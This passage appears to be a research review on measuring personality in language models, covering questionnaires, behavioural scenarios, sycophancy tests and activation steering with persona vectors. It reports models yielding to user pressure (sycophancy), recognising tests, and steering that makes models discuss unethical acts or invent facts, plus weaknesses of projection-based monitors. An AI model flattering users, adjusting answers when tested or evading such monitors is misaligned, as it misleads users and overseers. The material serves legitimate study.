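For each of nine models, Liu and colleagues correlated the 20-number profile in one setting with the profile in another. (They list ten models in describing the experiment, two of them fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but their results refer to nine.) The correlations averaged 0.76. The two advice settings were the most alike, at 0.89, while the profiles for first-person choices and for carrying out tasks correlated at only 0.63.

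Measurement error explains little of this, because dividing 0.76 by the reliability of 0.963 raises it only to 0.79. The profiles of the hypothetical model that picks option B 79 per cent of the time would correlate at about 0.95 across settings, so real models must change their choices between settings more than chance alone would cause.

Liu and colleagues also compared each model's highest and lowest scores on each pattern across the four settings. The difference averaged 23.4 points, about as large as the average gap of 22.7 points between these profiles and the models' questionnaire answers. With a difference of about that size, a model might choose the organised option in 24 of 40 situations of its own and in 33 of 40 when advising someone else. Llama-3.1-8B had a larger difference on Organisation, at 32.5 points.

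Chance inflates this measure because the highest score minus the lowest can never be negative. With 40 scenarios per setting, a model with a true rate of 75 per cent in every setting would still show an average range of about 14 points. The correlations are therefore better evidence of real change than the 23.4-point range.

The cause of the change is less clear, because the settings use different scenarios. A model that seems less organised when it carries out tasks may be responding to the role or to the material, such as meeting notes instead of spice jars. A cleaner experiment would present the same mess four times and change only whether the model owns it, gives advice about it or has to clear it up. The fall from 0.933 to 0.76 shows that a profile measured in one kind of use is a poor guide to another, but it doesn't show that the role alone is responsible.

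### Prompted personalities in different conversations

All of these scenarios test the default assistant persona. A developer may instead assign a personality in the prompt and expect it to last through different kinds of conversation. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) tested whether it does by telling an agent that it was high or low on one Big Five trait and having it talk to a second agent with no assigned personality. The paper does not name the language model behind the agents.

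The agents held four kinds of conversation. In the ice-breaker, the agent answered casual questions about itself. In the negotiation, it played a buyer seeking a refund from a seller who wanted a bad review removed. In the survival task, the agent and its partner started with opposite rankings of five artworks and had to agree on the order in which to rescue them from a museum fire. In the fourth, the agent comforted someone in distress.

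Agreeable agents conceded more in both conversations that required a decision. In the negotiation, highly agreeable buyers had given up more than 40 per cent of their refund by the final turns, while disagreeable ones had mostly given up less than 10 per cent. In the museum task, the researchers added up how many places each artwork had moved from the agent's first ranking. The total would be 12 if the agent fully accepted its partner's order. It was about 6 or 7 for highly agreeable agents and below 3 for disagreeable ones.

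Other traits had different effects in the two tasks. In the museum discussions, highly extraverted agents reached agreement 80 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for introverted agents. In the negotiation, the figures were 10 and 20 per cent. Agents high in neuroticism reached agreement more often than calm ones in the museum discussions (90 against 30 per cent) but less often in the negotiation (0 against 10 per cent).

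These rates should be treated with caution because they are all multiples of 10 per cent, which suggests ten conversations per condition. If so, the reversal for extraversion in the negotiation depends on a single conversation. Even the largest difference among the ten comparisons, 90 against 30 per cent, would have a p-value of only about 0.02 before correcting for multiple comparisons.

The amount of variation also depended on how the researchers measured personality. A word-counting program gave agreeable agents a score of about 10.3 for positive-emotion words and disagreeable ones about 4.6, and these scores barely changed across the four conversations. When a language model that knew the context rated the agents' personalities, the differences between agents high and low in a trait were larger in the ice-breaker and the museum task than in the negotiation and the comforting conversation.

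Han, Kwon and Gratch interpret the variation through Whole Trait Theory, which treats a person's trait as a range of momentary states. An extravert, for example, is talkative on average but less so at a funeral. On this view, the agents were adapting to the situation much as people do. That is plausible, but the theory can fit almost any pattern unless researchers predict beforehand which situations will bring out a trait. To compare the agents with people, researchers would also need people to hold the same conversations. Han, Kwon and Gratch leave open whether the agents' adjustments work the way people's do.

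*Measure what Matters* (2025) gives detailed personas a situational judgement test, which employers use to ask how applicants would handle difficult cases. Its examples include a police officer who insists on order and another who relies on rapport, and their choices matched their written characters, their questionnaire profiles and the judgement of experts. Since the persona descriptions already contain those dispositions, the agreement is evidence that a model can follow a character description into new situations, but little evidence of how it would act without one.

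### Shopping choices and a theory of human choice

A theory of human choice may predict which way a model's behaviour will shift between situations. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested one such theory in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, using about 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. They used twelve models: four sizes of Qwen 3, three of Gemma 3, and one each of Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM 5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT 5.4.

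The theory, by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, holds that people first decide what kind of purchase they are making, by comparing it with past ones, and then weigh price and quality accordingly. The value of a product is:

value = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price)

Suppose a fancy jar of jam costs $3 more than a plain one and scores 20 points higher on a quality scale. If a shopper gives quality a weight of 1 and price a weight of 5, the extra quality counts for 20 and the extra $3 counts for 15, so the shopper buys the fancy jar. If the shopper sees jam as a staple and the weight on price rises to 8, the extra $3 counts for 24, and the shopper buys the plain jar.

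Before each choice, Sun and colleagues added a sentence that framed the purchase as either a treat or a practical matter. Every model chose the expensive product more often after a treat sentence, as people do, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it. The researchers compared types of product only in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, where the effect was strongest for products that could be either a treat or a staple, as the theory predicts.

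The resemblance weakened when the researchers examined how the models reached these choices. They varied price and quality separately and estimated how strongly each affected the decision. According to the theory, thinking of a purchase as a treat should make a shopper care less about price and more about quality. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and sentence type showed both changes, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Another 62 per cent showed one change, and 12 per cent showed neither. This analysis excludes GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash because their token probabilities are not available.

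The models responded sensibly to price and quality. Doubling the price ratio lowered the share of expensive choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling the quality ratio raised it by 44. Context also shifted their choices in the same direction as it shifts people's, but apparently through a different process. This difference from humans is partly an inference, because Sun and colleagues took their predictions from earlier studies of people and did not give people the same questions.

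Larger models were not reliably more consistent. The sentence about the purchase affected Gemma 3 27B roughly three times as much as Gemma 3 4B, while the two larger Qwen 3 models were less affected than the two smaller ones. Reasoning before answering did not reduce the effect in Qwen 3 and increased it in the 8B and 14B versions. Adding a single sentence could therefore substantially change a one-prompt measurement of a model's preference for expensive goods, even in a recent commercial model. But the direction of the change would be fairly predictable, which is the kind of consistency that Mischel and Shoda looked for in people.

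### The limits of forced choice and model-written scenarios

Forced choice makes answers easy to count, but it excludes many of the responses a model would ordinarily give. An assistant asked about the groceries might put away the frozen food and leave the rest, or ask whether anyone is about to cook. Liu and colleagues told the scenario writer not to include such compromises. The design can show which of two approaches a model prefers when it has to pick one, but not how often it would take either unprompted.

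The options also combine actions with statements of preference. In the spice-jar scenario, the organised option includes the words "I'm drawn to a setup where each spice has a fixed address". A model that picks it is both choosing an action and endorsing a statement about its preferences, so the measure is closer to a questionnaire than the word "behavioural" suggests.

Even when models carry out tasks, the program records the choice they state and does not check their work. In one of the steered examples, Llama-3.1-8B announced that it would keep a set of meeting notes in their original order, then sorted them into labelled sections. The program counted this response as the looser option because it recorded only the announcement.

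The order of the options also affects the answers. When Lee and colleagues swapped the options in TRAIT, 33.5 per cent of answers on the Big Five and 28.2 per cent on the Dark Triad changed. Fewer answers changed than on the BFI (62 per cent), though the BFI's five-point scale gives an answer more ways to change. To reduce the problem, Lee and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over both orders, and Sun and colleagues presented each pair of products both ways round. Liu and colleagues always put the controlled option second and report no test with the order reversed, so they cannot separate a preference for orderliness or caution from a preference for option B.

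Language models wrote most of the material in these studies. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios for Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote those in TRAIT, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the products and purchase sentences for Sun and colleagues. A model can produce thousands of clear contrasts quickly, but they will reflect how that model portrays an organised or agreeable person. TRAIT also tested GPT-4, which therefore answered questions whose style it had helped to create.

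Human checks deal with part of this problem. Two psychologists reviewed 200 TRAIT items and identified which answers were meant to be high or low on the trait with 97.5 per cent accuracy. Liu and colleagues reviewed their scenarios by hand and removed options that did not express the intended behaviour. Such reviews can confirm that an option means what its writer intended, but not that the two options are equally attractive. The models' strong tendency to choose option B suggests that the options may not be equally attractive, and collecting answers from a sample of people would help to test this.

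One of Liu and colleagues' arguments against questionnaires is that advanced models can recognise a test and adjust their answers. A kitchen dilemma that ends with two labelled options is also fairly easy to recognise as a test.

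## Comparative studies: whether self-description predicts behaviour

To test whether a model's self-description predicts its behaviour, researchers have to give the same model both a questionnaire and a task. Han and colleagues did so in 2025 and found that tuned models described themselves consistently, but that these descriptions were poor predictors of what the models did. In 2026, members of the same group, Kocielnik and colleagues, argued that Big Five questionnaires may be too general to predict any particular act.

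### Steadier answers after tuning

Han and colleagues first used only two questionnaires, the BFI and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire. The second asks people how well they control themselves and pursue their goals. They gave both to six base models and their tuned versions, asking each model every item three times under each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures, for 27 answers per item.

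The tuned models' scores varied less on five of the six scales, with no significant change for agreeableness. The paper gives two sets of figures for this drop. The introduction reports 40.0 per cent for the Big Five and 45.1 per cent for self-regulation, without naming a measure. A figure caption gives 60 to 66 per cent, measured by the median absolute deviation (the typical distance of a score from the middle score). Extreme runs have little effect on this measure, so both sets could be right if the introduction used one that is more sensitive to them, such as the standard deviation.

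The tuned models' scores on different scales were also more consistent with one another. Self-regulation rose with conscientiousness, openness, agreeableness and extraversion and fell with neuroticism, mostly as it does in people. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were reliably linked to self-regulation. Han and colleagues interpret the tuned models' pattern as a more consolidated personality profile. But a preference for answers that flatter the model would produce the same pattern, because a run with a more favourable self-description would score better on every scale.

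### From questionnaires to tasks

The researchers then gave four tasks to twelve tuned models. Six were small (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B) and six were large (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o).

- In the Columbia Card Task, the number of cards a model turns over measures its risk-taking.
- In the implicit association test, the model assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two groups, such as Black and White. The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no preference.
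- In the calibration task, the model answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It then sees its answer again and gives a second rating. One score compares confidence with accuracy, and another compares the two ratings. Half the questions involve invented names, which a well-calibrated model should be unsure about.
- The conformity task follows Solomon Asch's experiments on people who gave in to a group. The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. The sycophancy score is how often it switches.

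For most pairs of trait and task, Han and colleagues used research on people to predict the direction of the relationship. For instance, extraverts tend to take more risks, and people high in openness tend to stereotype less. The researchers then checked whether each model's trait and task scores varied in the predicted direction across runs.

About 24 per cent of the associations were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the same direction as in humans, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Chance alone would make only about 5 per cent of associations significant at the usual threshold, so self-reports and behaviour may well have been related in some models, but not in a consistent direction. More agreeable self-reports were associated with less sycophancy among the six small models and more sycophancy among the six large ones. Pooling all twelve gives no significant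 association. An agreeableness score therefore helps predict a model's sycophancy only if someone has already measured how the two are related in that model.

Larger models did somewhat better. In the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 43 to 50 per cent of all associations had the same direction as in humans, compared with 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B. Only the figure for Qwen3 235B differed reliably from chance, and one such result among twelve models could be luck.

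### Telling a model to be agreeable

A developer might not care what a default assistant says about itself if a prompt can change how it acts. Han and colleagues tested whether prompts can do this, using short persona descriptions in three styles taken from earlier research. One reads, "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." If the models resembled agreeable people, this prompt should have made them give way to the user more often. Other prompts described a disciplined, goal-oriented character, which should have made the models turn over fewer cards.

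In logistic regressions that used a run's scores to predict whether its prompt contained the agreeable persona, the coefficient (β) was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness but only 0.03 for sycophancy (p = 0.67). A rise of one standard deviation in the agreeableness score multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52, while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. The coefficients therefore measure how easily the persona can be detected from the scores, not how many points the scores moved.

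Across the three styles, the coefficient ranged from 3.6 to 4.4 for agreeableness and from −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy. At least one style had a statistically significant effect on sycophancy, but even the largest coefficient, 0.32, multiplies the odds by only about 1.4. The disciplined persona was easy to detect from self-reported self-regulation and even easier from conscientiousness, but not from the number of cards.

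Some of this gap may come from the tasks. A compassionate character has a good reason to stick to an answer that spares someone harm, and a disciplined player might work out how many cards earn the most points. The answers were also limited to a yes or no or a single number. Agents had more room to express themselves in the conversations that Han, Kwon and Gratch studied, and they did concede more when their prompt made them agreeable. So the result shows that a persona can change a model's self-description without changing a particular behaviour, but not that personas never affect behaviour.

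### A gap in levels

Liu and colleagues measured the gap between self-description and behaviour rather than the correlation. They converted the questionnaire answers of their Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models to a scale from 0 to 100, and compared them with the percentage of scenarios in which each model chose the matching option. The average gap was 22.7 points. It was at least 25 points for 34.4 per cent of the combinations of model and behavioural pattern, and at least 40 points for 20.0 per cent.

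The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for Negative Urgency, the tendency to act rashly when upset. The models often scored higher on this trait in their self-reports than in the scenarios. A bias toward flattering self-descriptions would produce the opposite pattern, so it cannot explain every mismatch.

However, the two scales measure different quantities. A model that answers "neither agree nor disagree" to every item on rashness scores 50, and if it never picks the rash option, its behavioural score is 0. The gap is 50 points, even though the model's choices don't contradict its answers. Similarly, a person who gives the middle answer about losing their temper does not necessarily lose it in half of all arguments. The size of the gap also doesn't show whether models that report more rashness choose the rash option more often than other models do. The 22.7-point figure is good evidence against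 reading a questionnaire score as a forecast of how often a model will do something, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated.

### Asking about one specific act

The social psychologist Icek Ajzen built the Theory of Planned Behavior on the advantage that specific questions have over general ones. In the theory, a person's intention to act depends on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have over it. The intention then predicts the act. Questions based on the theory specify the act, its target, the context and the time.

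Kocielnik and colleagues wrote questions of this kind for four tasks much like the earlier ones. Each task had two strategies, and each questionnaire asked about one of them. For the card game, the strategies were avoiding losses and seeking gains. For the moral dilemmas, they were relying on one's own judgement and deferring when uncertain. The model rated statements about the strategy from 1 to 7, then did the task without any instruction to act in line with its ratings. A higher behavioural score meant that the model's behaviour more closely matched the strategy in the questionnaire.

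The researchers tested eleven models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.1, Phi-4 and Mistral Large. In the first experiment, the models completed the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation. Ratings and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average across the card game, the dilemmas and the calibration task. The best Big Five traits for these tasks correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07. Of the 88 correlations with Big Five traits, three were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and two of those three were in the opposite direction to the one expected.

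Models varied widely around the average of 0.40. With the implicit association test included, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.75 and Qwen3 235B 0.72, while Phi-4 averaged −0.11 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.53. The two Claude models were at opposite ends of the range despite coming from the same developer.

The comparison also favours the specific questions because they tell the model which strategy the researchers are interested in, while the Big Five items mention no task. Kocielnik and colleagues accept this asymmetry, since specificity is the advantage they wanted to test.

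The other problem is that the Big Five scores were barely repeatable. When the researchers ran the same combination of seed, temperature and system prompt in a new conversation, a model's scores correlated with its earlier ones at only 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the trait. Because the variation in scores was almost all noise, it could not predict behaviour. Openness became much more repeatable (0.61) when the researchers gave the models different characters to play. Its correlation with risk-taking in a shared conversation then rose from 0.06 to 0.21, about the usual level for a broad trait in people. The paper treats this increase as no more than suggestive, and openness did not predict behaviour in the calibration or implicit association tasks. Still, the Big Five do not necessarily predict behaviour as poorly as the near-zero correlations suggest.

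### Separate conversations

If a company tests a model with a questionnaire and then deploys it, customers' chats won't include the ratings the model gave. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The table gives the correlations between ratings and behaviour in both conditions. The last two columns show how consistent each measure was between the two conditions.

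| Task | Shared conversation | Separate conversations | Ratings repeat | Behaviour repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit association | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Some agreement between ratings and behaviour remained for calibration, but none for sycophancy. In the card game, agreement was low to begin with and did not drop significantly. The relation was best preserved for implicit association, but it was negative, meaning that the models' ratings reliably disagreed with how they sorted words.

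Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive average across tasks, at 0.65 and 0.66. Qwen3 235B, which had looked like the exception in the 2025 study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

The researchers also gave each model 30 characters to play, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. The characters made the ratings more repeatable between conversations but did not restore agreement. Agreement on sycophancy rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, agreement on calibration fell from 0.53 to 0.38, and no model that had lost agreement regained it. Most of these descriptions concern jobs and interests, so they give a model little reason to defer more or less to a user. The failure of the agreeable persona in the earlier study is stronger evidence, because that prompt described the relevant trait directly.

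### Common cause or priming

Kocielnik and colleagues offer two explanations for agreement between a model's self-ratings and its behaviour. Training may have given the model a stable tendency that shapes both, or the questionnaire and the model's answers to it may prime what the model does next. Moving the task to a new conversation should remove the effect of priming but not that of a stable tendency.

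The evidence for priming is strong for sycophancy. After a questionnaire about relying on their own judgement, the models almost never gave way to the user. They gave way in 43 per cent of dilemmas after a questionnaire about deferring when uncertain, and in 55 per cent with no questionnaire. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 changed the most. They hardly ever gave way when the questionnaire and dilemmas were in the same conversation, but did so in at least three-quarters of dilemmas when the two were separate. The researchers varied what came before the task, so this is experimental evidence and not just a correlation.

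Even the Big Five inventory, which mentions neither dilemmas nor cards, affected how models behaved. Models that had just completed it gave way in 17 per cent of dilemmas instead of 55 per cent, and turned over an average of 13.2 cards instead of 8.9. A safety test that puts a questionnaire before the task could therefore make a model look much less sycophantic than it will be in use, so the paper recommends running the two in separate conversations.

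The case for a common cause is harder to make. According to the paper, self-ratings and behaviour should still agree across separate conversations when the behaviour is stable. Sycophancy fits this explanation, since neither the agreement nor the behaviour carried over. But behaviour was about equally stable in the card game (0.41) and the calibration task (0.45), while agreement across conversations was 0.12 for the card game and 0.53 for calibration. The self-ratings explain some of this difference, because both measures must be reasonably stable to agree across conversations, and the ratings were much more stable for calibration (0.81) than for the card game (0.23).

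The implicit association test shows that stability is not enough either. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret its negative correlation to mean that models with stronger intentions to avoid bias produce more biased answers, perhaps because safety training changed what the models say without changing their associations. The scoring may provide a simpler explanation. If a model rates "sort the words without bias" 7 and "sort them by intuition" 3, then sorts the words in the same stereotyped way both times, its behaviour matches the strategy it rated low and not the one it rated high. This gives a negative correlation even though the behaviour never changed.

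The data look much like this. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that the results form two separate clusters, one for each strategy, with no gradual trend connecting them. They also found that the shift in ratings between the two strategies had a correlation of only 0.16 with the shift in raw bias scores. The same scoring could also help explain why behaviour on this test appeared to repeat almost perfectly. The models reliably endorsed fairness and reliably sorted words by stereotype, but the negative correlation doesn't show that one tendency produced both, and they could be separate results of training.

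Calibration is the best remaining candidate for a common cause, but the evidence for it depends on a few models. In separate conversations, the correlation was 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.95 for Qwen3 235B and 0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, but 0.15 or below for seven of the other eight models. The researchers call this case provisional because the two strategies (matching confidence to accuracy and keeping confidence stable) are not opposites, so they could not check it by comparing shifts. The separate conversations also shared a system prompt, which could have influenced both measures even if the models had no lasting trait.

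In the card game, by contrast, comparing shifts raised the correlation in shared conversations from 0.22 to 0.46. This was also the only task in which ratings and behaviour rose together gradually within a single strategy. But the agreement was weak in separate conversations, and the questionnaire had a large effect on play. The models turned over 8.1 cards after questions about avoiding losses, 18.9 after questions about seeking gains, and 8.9 with no questionnaire, so their default was already cautious.

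Experiments with prompts and questionnaires can reveal priming directly, but researchers can only infer a common cause from any link between ratings and behaviour that remains once the priming is removed. A more direct test would change the suspected cause inside the model and check whether ratings and behaviour both shift. Kocielnik and colleagues leave the study of model internals to future work, because outside researchers cannot inspect the activations of proprietary models such as Claude and Gemini.

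### How far the human baseline helps

Self-description correlates only weakly with behaviour in people too, so weak correlations alone would not make a model's personality an illusion. If a model's correlation were 0.20 for every pair of trait and task, which is the usual ceiling for people, only about 17 per cent of the associations would be significant with 27 independent runs. Han and colleagues found more, at 24 per cent.

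But nearly all of those significant associations would run in the human direction, and only about half did in the actual models. The human baseline can explain why there were few associations, but not why their directions were inconsistent. The models' self-reports may still have carried some information about behaviour, but the trait names did not reliably indicate what that information was.

The human baseline for specific intentions, a correlation of about 0.47, is harder to match. Models come close when the questionnaire and the task share a conversation, averaging 0.40, but priming produced some of that correlation. In separate conversations, the correlations for calibration, sycophancy and the card game average about 0.2 if each task counts equally. People can remember a questionnaire they answered earlier, so separate conversations may be a harder test than people usually face. But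 they are the right test for using a questionnaire to predict what a model will do in someone else's chat.

The human figures describe differences between people, so their nearest equivalent is a comparison between models. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models with higher neuroticism scores turned over fewer cards, as the human results would predict. They suggest that self-reports could help a developer choose between models, but the evidence is weak because they compared only eleven. Of the eight pairs of trait and task they tested this way, only one other gave a significant result, and it was opposite to the human pattern, with models that rated themselves more open showing more implicit bias.

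## How a trait direction is found, read and changed

In open-weight models, researchers can use a trait direction to try to shift a suspected tendency without changing the prompt. For agreeableness, the direction is the difference between the model's average activation when it is being agreeable and its average activation when it is being disagreeable. Researchers can measure how far any activation lies along this direction, push the activation further along it, or remove the activation's component in that direction.

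### The difference of means

The most common method needs no training. A researcher prompts the model to produce one set of replies that shows the trait and another that does not, and records the activations at a chosen layer. Averaging each set gives two means, and subtracting one from the other gives the direction:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Many researchers then divide v by its length, written ‖v‖, to get a direction exactly one unit long:

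u = v / ‖v‖

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the average activation is (4, 3) for agreeable replies and (1, −1) for disagreeable ones. The difference is (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing the difference by its length gives the unit direction, (0.6, 0.8).

Subtracting one mean from the other cancels whatever the two sets of replies share, such as being in English and about groceries. It keeps all the differences between them, including those unrelated to the trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example for formality, in which one prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance and the other asks for a text to a friend about the quarter. The replies will also differ in length and audience. In the two-number example, if the second number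 mostly tracked length, the direction (0.6, 0.8) would point more towards long replies than towards agreeable ones.

One remedy is to match the pairs closely. For each Big Five trait, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences that share a topic, length and grammatical structure but express opposite ends of the trait. Averaging over many pairs also helps because accidental differences tend to cancel, though any difference that appears in every pair remains.

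#### Which tokens and which layer

A reply of 200 tokens has 200 activations at every layer, so the researcher must decide which ones to average. *Persona Non Grata* takes only the last token of each sentence. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes each direction in three ways, from the prompt average, the reply average and the last prompt token, and uses the reply average in its experiments. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) reports that reply averages carry a stronger signal than prompt tokens. However, an agreeable reply contains agreeable words, so a direction computed from reply averages may partly describe wording the model has already produced rather than what led the model to produce it.

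Each layer gives its own direction. *Persona Matters* steers about halfway through each model. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tries many layers, adding the direction at each with a coefficient of 2.0, and keeps the layer that produces the strongest trait expression while a judge still rates the text at least 50 out of 100 for coherence. Because this kind of search picks the most favourable result, researchers need to test the chosen layer on new questions to find out how well it works.

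### Reading, adding and removing

To read a trait from an activation h, the researcher multiplies its numbers by the matching numbers in the unit direction and adds up the results. The total is the projection:

projection = h · u

For the activation (2, 1), this gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering adds a chosen number of units, the steering coefficient α, along the direction:

h′ = h + αu

With α = 3, the activation (2, 1) becomes (3.8, 3.4) and its projection rises to 5. Removing the direction, also called ablation, subtracts exactly as much of it as the activation contains:

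h′ = h − (h · u)u

The activation (2, 1) then becomes (0.8, −0.6), and its projection is 0.

A projection means little without something to compare it with. In the example, the mean projection is 4.8 for agreeable activations and −0.2 for disagreeable ones, so an activation with a projection of 2 is slightly on the disagreeable side of the midpoint, 2.3. Removing the direction would set the projection to zero, which is close to the disagreeable mean rather than neutral.

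Removal also differs from steering with a negative coefficient. A coefficient of −2 would move (2, 1) to the same place as removal does, but it would move the disagreeable mean from −0.2 to −2.2, while removal would bring both projections to zero. Researchers can also cap the projection, which changes an activation only when its projection exceeds a chosen limit.

Steering coefficients from different papers are hard to compare because some researchers multiply the unit direction by the coefficient and others multiply the raw difference. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) uses the raw difference. In the example, a coefficient of 2.5 would add a vector of length 12.5 with the raw difference, but one of length 2.5 with the unit direction.

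### From word pairs to persona vectors

Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023. In their simplest examples, they subtracted GPT-2 XL's activations for one prompt, such as "Hate", from its activations for another, such as "Love", and added the difference to the model's activations as it generated text. In 2024, Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition and used it on Llama 2 chat models. Their method averages the difference over many pairs of prompts, so it depends less on the quirks of any one pair.

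Both methods require someone to write the contrasting examples. Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated that work in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and most later studies of trait directions use some version of their method. A researcher supplies a trait's name and a plain-language description. A stronger language model then writes five system prompts that encourage the trait, five that discourage it, and 40 questions likely to bring it out. Researchers use half the questions to find the direction and the rest to test it.

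Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) report the numbers for the next stage in *Steer Like the LLM*. The target model writes ten replies to every combination of the ten system prompts and 20 extraction questions, producing 1,000 replies under encouraging prompts and 1,000 under discouraging ones. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores how strongly each reply shows the trait and how coherent it is. The researcher discards incoherent replies, replies to encouraging prompts that score below 50 out of 100 for the trait, and replies to discouraging prompts that score above 50. The direction is the difference between the mean activations of the two groups of remaining replies, averaged over the reply tokens.

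Chen and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information), with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. According to Izawa and colleagues, Chen's team tested every fourth layer to find the best one for steering. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, they used layer 16 for hallucination and layer 20 for the other traits. In Llama, which has 32 layers, they used layer 16.

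The method is practical to use on a large scale. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240 traits, from "speculative" to "acerbic". *PERSONA* (2026) reports that directions for Llama-3-8B remained effective when small open models wrote the contrasting prompts. Automatically written prompts can still introduce unintended differences. For example, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which adapts the method for base models, describes an evil character called Alex in three sentences, with a chessboard metaphor and the phrase "quiet malice", but describes a good Alex in one plain sentence about his ethical compass. A direction extracted from pairs like this may partly encode a melodramatic writing style rather than evil.

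#### When extraction fails

Filtering makes the contrast cleaner, but it can leave no examples to average. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to find directions for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. When the system prompt contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write the positive examples, so there was no positive mean to subtract the negative mean from.

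The researchers then extracted an evil direction from a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b and added it to the original model, which began to express the trait even though the standard method could not find the direction there. An extraction may therefore fail because a model refuses to play a part, even if it represents the trait internally.

The judge is another source of error, because how it interprets a trait determines which replies count. Zeng and colleagues compared GPT-4.1-mini with gpt-oss-20b as judges of steered replies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For evil, hallucination and sycophancy, the two judges' scores rose in similar ways as steering grew stronger. This agreement is reassuring for those three traits, but two language models could misinterpret a trait in the same way.

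#### Monitoring and steering

Chen and colleagues used the directions to predict how a model was about to behave. They took the activation at the last token of the prompt and projected it onto the trait direction. Across system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, the projections correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with the judge's scores for the model's replies. Much of this correlation came from distinguishing encouraging prompts from discouraging ones, and it was weaker among prompts of the same kind. The method is therefore better at detecting an obvious change of persona than a subtle one.

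Monitoring may also work less well when a model is playing another character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-extracted trait directions under different prompted personas and found that a trait such as assertiveness had a different direction under each. These differences were associated with differences in steering effects and in how well the directions worked as probes. A direction found in the default assistant may therefore be least dependable when it is used to check whether the model has moved away from that persona.

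Chen and colleagues added a multiple of the direction to the activations while the models wrote their replies. The evil direction led the models to discuss unethical acts, the sycophancy direction made them flatter the user, and the hallucination direction made them invent facts. Subtracting a direction suppressed the trait, though strong steering either way can damage the text. They also used the directions to predict and limit personality changes during fine-tuning.

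Chen and colleagues extracted the directions from replies that already showed the trait, yet adding them to the model's activations caused new replies to show it. They don't know exactly why this works, but they suggest that a persona persists over many tokens, so signs of it in the recent text also indicate what is coming next.

### Features, neurons and attention heads

A direction in the residual stream mixes contributions from many parts of the model. Some researchers try to break the direction down or find the parts that produce it.

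#### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of possible ingredients, using only a few at a time. An encoder works out how much of each ingredient an activation contains, and a decoder adds them back together:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, called a feature, and most of the amounts z are close to zero. Suppose the features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder could represent the vector (3, 4) as 3 times the first feature plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Training favours representations with fewer active features, so the encoder would tend to use only the third.

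*Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) uses a ready-made autoencoder, trained on a large collection of chatbot conversations, for layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It decomposes the activation differences for each personality trait into features, ranks them by how much they matter to the trait, and lists those that promote it separately from those that suppress it. A researcher can then increase or reduce individual features. The autoencoder was trained without personality labels, so its features might separate traits that a difference of means would blend, such as kindness and politeness. But someone still has to work out what each feature represents.

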